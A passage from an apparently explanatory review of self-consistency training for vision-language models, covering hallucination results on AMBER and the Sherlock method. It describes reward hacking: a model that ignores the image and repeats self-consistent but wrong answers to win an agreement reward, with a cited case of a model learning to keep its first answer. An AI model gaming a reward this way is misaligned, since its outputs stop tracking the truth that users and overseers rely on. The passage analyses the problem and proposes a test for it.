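| Relation | 77 | 74 |

The signal is strong for invented objects but weaker for relations, where about a quarter of the "no" answers were wrong, so the training sometimes penalises a true statement. Each percentage is also imprecise because the 100 questions were split over three types and two answers.

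On AMBER, the share of LLaVA-1.5's descriptions that contained a hallucination fell from 36.4% to 10.3%. Shorter or vaguer descriptions could explain part of that drop, but the model's F1 score on AMBER's yes-or-no questions also rose from 74.7% to 85.2%, which description length cannot explain. The trained model does not review its answers, so both gains are in single-pass answering.

### Can a model learn to agree with itself?

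A model's answers can be consistent even if it ignores the image. Suppose it mentions a fork whenever it describes a dining table, and always answers "yes" when asked whether there is a fork. Its descriptions and answers will always agree, even when the table has no fork. A reward for agreement would favour these responses over a correct "no" that contradicts the description.

*Sherlock* has the same problem in its third stage, which treats a response as preferred when three revisions match. Each revision is based on the previous response, so the three are not independent, and a model that repeats a wrong answer would pass the test.

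The survey by Chen and colleagues describes such self-confirming loops as a typical failure of self-improvement. It ranks a model's judgement of its own work as the weakest training signal and formal verification as the strongest. Wang and colleagues provide some direct support, since their model learned little more than to keep its first answer when doing so earned the highest reward. Their experiment shows how a reward can encourage repetition, but because they used an answer key, it doesn't show that training for agreement made a model ignore the image.

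The best evidence that these methods do more than make a model agree with itself is that both improved results on tests with outside labels. AMBER's annotations do not depend on whether the model's answers agree, and Sherlock's first answers improved by 0.9 points during the stage without annotations. The gain on AMBER is large enough to make self-agreement alone an unlikely explanation. Sherlock's gain is less convincing because models can answer many benchmark questions without seeing the image. A more direct test would replace the image after training and measure whether the model's answers change with it, even when its earlier answers all agree.
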